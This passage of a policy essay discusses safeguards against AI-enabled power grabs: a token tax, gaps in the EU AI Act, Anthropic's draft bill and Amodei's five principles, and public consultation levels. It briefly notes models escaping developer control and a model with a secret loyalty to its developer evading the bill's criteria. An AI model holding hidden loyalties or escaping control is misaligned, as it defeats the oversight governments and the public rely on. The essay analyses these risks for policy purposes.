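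Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they argue that leaders may consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards adopted early could stop a plan from forming. That seems plausible for an opportunist, but less so for someone already determined to stay in office.

### Taxes on AI use

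A tax on AI is a safeguard against gradual disempowerment in the future, since no documented case so far has depended on a state no longer needing its workers' taxes. *Position* favours a "token tax", a surcharge on the pieces of text that a model processes for a customer. At a rate of 10%, the government would collect 10 cents for every $1 a customer spends on AI use. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, so even countries without AI companies would receive some revenue.

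Developers could under-report the number of tokens, so cloud companies would check the figures in three stages. They would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, the developer would pay an average rate for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its answers. The first two methods are still research problems, so a government that introduced the tax today would need the third.

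A company could avoid the tax by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. *Position* suggests an international register of advanced chips to find such companies. The register would also show governments who can run powerful AI. The United States might retaliate against a country that taxed its AI companies, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services. Countries acting together would be harder to intimidate.

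The tax would also be unlikely to replace the tax revenue from workers. Suppose an employee pays $15,000 a year in tax, and the employer replaces them with AI that uses $5,000 worth of tokens. A 10% tax on those tokens would raise $500, a thirtieth of the lost revenue. Under the rules in *Position*, it would raise nothing, because the tax applies only to final consumers to avoid discouraging investment. The government could recover part of the loss by taxing the employer's higher profits.

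*Position* argues that governments should pass a token tax before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens. The timing makes sense, but a government funded mainly by token taxes would depend on AI companies much as an oil state depends on oil. The tax moves money from companies to the state, and citizens benefit only if they can still make the state spend it on them.

### The EU AI Act

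The European Union already has a law, the AI Act of 2024, that sets stricter duties for uses of AI it classes as high-risk. These uses include judging whether someone should get credit, pricing health insurance, deciding who receives public benefits, and keeping electricity and water supplies safe. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, and let a person override or stop the system.

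An amendment in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, SlimmeCheck, is the case that fits the Act best. The city tested it thoroughly and dropped it without being legally required to, so the Act would matter more for a less careful city. The Act would have changed little in the other cases, even if they had happened in the EU, because the officials in Henan, the US health department and the Canadian police needed little or no AI. The credit category also excludes software that detects financial fraud, so a bank might escape these duties for a system that a government could later use to find donors to a protest.

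The Act doesn't cover AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a targeting system like Lavender. The word "exclusively" offers some protection, because the Act would cover a military system once police began using it too. But a government could have its security service watch protesters and argue that the Act didn't cover the system.

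The duties mostly address systems that are unsafe, inaccurate or unfair. An accurate payment system could meet many of these duties and still let a president's office cut off any household. The Act gives regulators more power, but they have the least control over soldiers and spies, who could do the most to help someone seize power.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with some members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Developers could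 pay the evaluators who tested their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. According to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026), a federal judge, not an agency, would decide whether to halt a model, and the bill would override some state laws.

Advocates of AI safety were angry about Anthropic's AI bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill on the same subject. He thought it arguably made a dangerous release even harder to prevent and looked like a victory for the company's business interests.

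Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language. It did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas were too new. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded. He argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill shows what it is asking for, so the draft revealed how weak a compromise Anthropic would accept. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to rewrite part of the text.

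### Amodei's outline

On 30 November Dario Amodei published a stronger proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that, under the proposal, the government could block a model's internal training and use as well as its release. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

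This outline met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping rules to suit itself. Expensive tests could indeed protect Anthropic, because a large company can afford them more easily than a new competitor.

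Critics on the other side think Amodei asks too little of his own company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve the next one, but Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. In September, Dave Karpf (2026) objected to an earlier version of the plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that nobody should rely on the AI industry to police itself. In a newsletter about that article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that bank regulators are effective only because they can impose serious penalties.

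Amodei partly agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that cuts corners can endanger everyone. A legal power to block models would also largely answer Karpf's objection about penalties. A proposal can be right even if it serves its author's interests, but Congress has good reason to get advice from experts who take no money from AI companies.

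### Checks on developers or checks on governments

A government with the power to block dangerous models can also use it to threaten a company it dislikes. If the Pentagon had been able to stop Anthropic from training its next model, the company would have found it much harder to keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process" that would prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. The draft bill goes further by requiring a judge's approval. This would protect a developer from political pressure, but it would also delay the government when a model was dangerous. People will prefer a strong agency if they mainly fear reckless companies, or a judge if they mainly fear a president. A law could give each side part of what it wants by letting an agency halt a model immediately but ending the halt after a few days unless a judge confirmed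 it.

Neither plan would do much to prevent a coup. A model with a secret loyalty to its developer has not escaped the developer's control, so it might not meet any of the draft bill's conditions. The five principles in the November outline all regulate developers, and none limits what a president may do with AI. According to *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, by saanyaojha, Amodei had suggested such limits in an earlier essay, including restrictions on the domestic use of autonomous weapons and on companies that sell personal data. O'Keefe's plan, by contrast, regulates what the government deploys but leaves companies free to do what they like internally, so Congress would need to pass both kinds of law.

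### How much say the public has

Companies and governments often promise to consult the public about AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale, the Democracy Levels, for judging how much power these consultations have. The scale is meant mainly for panels of citizens chosen by lot, but it also works for decisions made in other ways, such as Anthropic's choice of who could use Mythos first.

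| Level | What the public process can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone | Anthropic's first list of Mythos users |
| L1 | Give advice on a question the organisation chose | A 2023 Anthropic project in which about a representative sample of Americans proposed principles for an AI model |
| L2 | Write a decision that takes effect unless the organisation vetoes it under rules set in advance | The same project, if Anthropic had fixed its criteria for accepting the results |
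| L3 | Make a binding decision | The same project, if Anthropic had promised to adopt the results |
| L4 | Make binding decisions that start automatically in set circumstances | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
| L5 | Also decide when and how such processes take place | No existing AI example |

A high level doesn't guarantee that a process is democratic. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on a post, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. A binding decision by a badly informed panel could also be worse than good non-binding advice. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess whether participants are representative and well informed, as well as whether the organisation can legally bind itself.

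A company can easily use the lower levels to look more democratic than it is. At L1 it chooses the question, interprets the answer and may ignore it. At higher levels, the people who select the panel and its expert witnesses gain influence. Ovadya and colleagues argue against leaving all this to governments, saying that companies can act faster and that politicians may themselves be trying to concentrate power.

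Both sides of the Pentagon dispute were at L0, since Hegseth wrote his contract clause and Anthropic wrote its limits without asking the public. O'Keefe's plan would come close to L4 if Congress counts as the democratic process, because it would require a binding vote on every major deployment in a protected area. The public would still influence those votes only by electing members of Congress, who also decide on taxes, wars and much else.

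### What the 2026 elections changed

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Newsweek that voters had signalled they were "unhappy about AI", Stanton reports. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis from the news site Transformer, concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also finds that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour stricter safety rules did well, so the industry's spending did not secure a friendly Congress.

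Candidates talked mainly about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale, so the election result is weak evidence of what voters think about military AI or government databases. A Congress that responded only to the campaign could pass popular laws on chatbots and data centres without restricting the president's own use of AI.

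Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects him to veto any AI regulation and thinks a majority large enough to override him is unlikely. Parthasarathy is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate after seeing how inaction hurt them.

The new majority doesn't need the president's signature to question officials and company executives under oath, demand contracts such as those between the Pentagon and its AI suppliers, or refuse to fund a system. The previous majority largely stopped using these powers in 2025. Voters have replaced that majority, but they can't replace the president, who decides how most federal agencies use AI, until November 2028.
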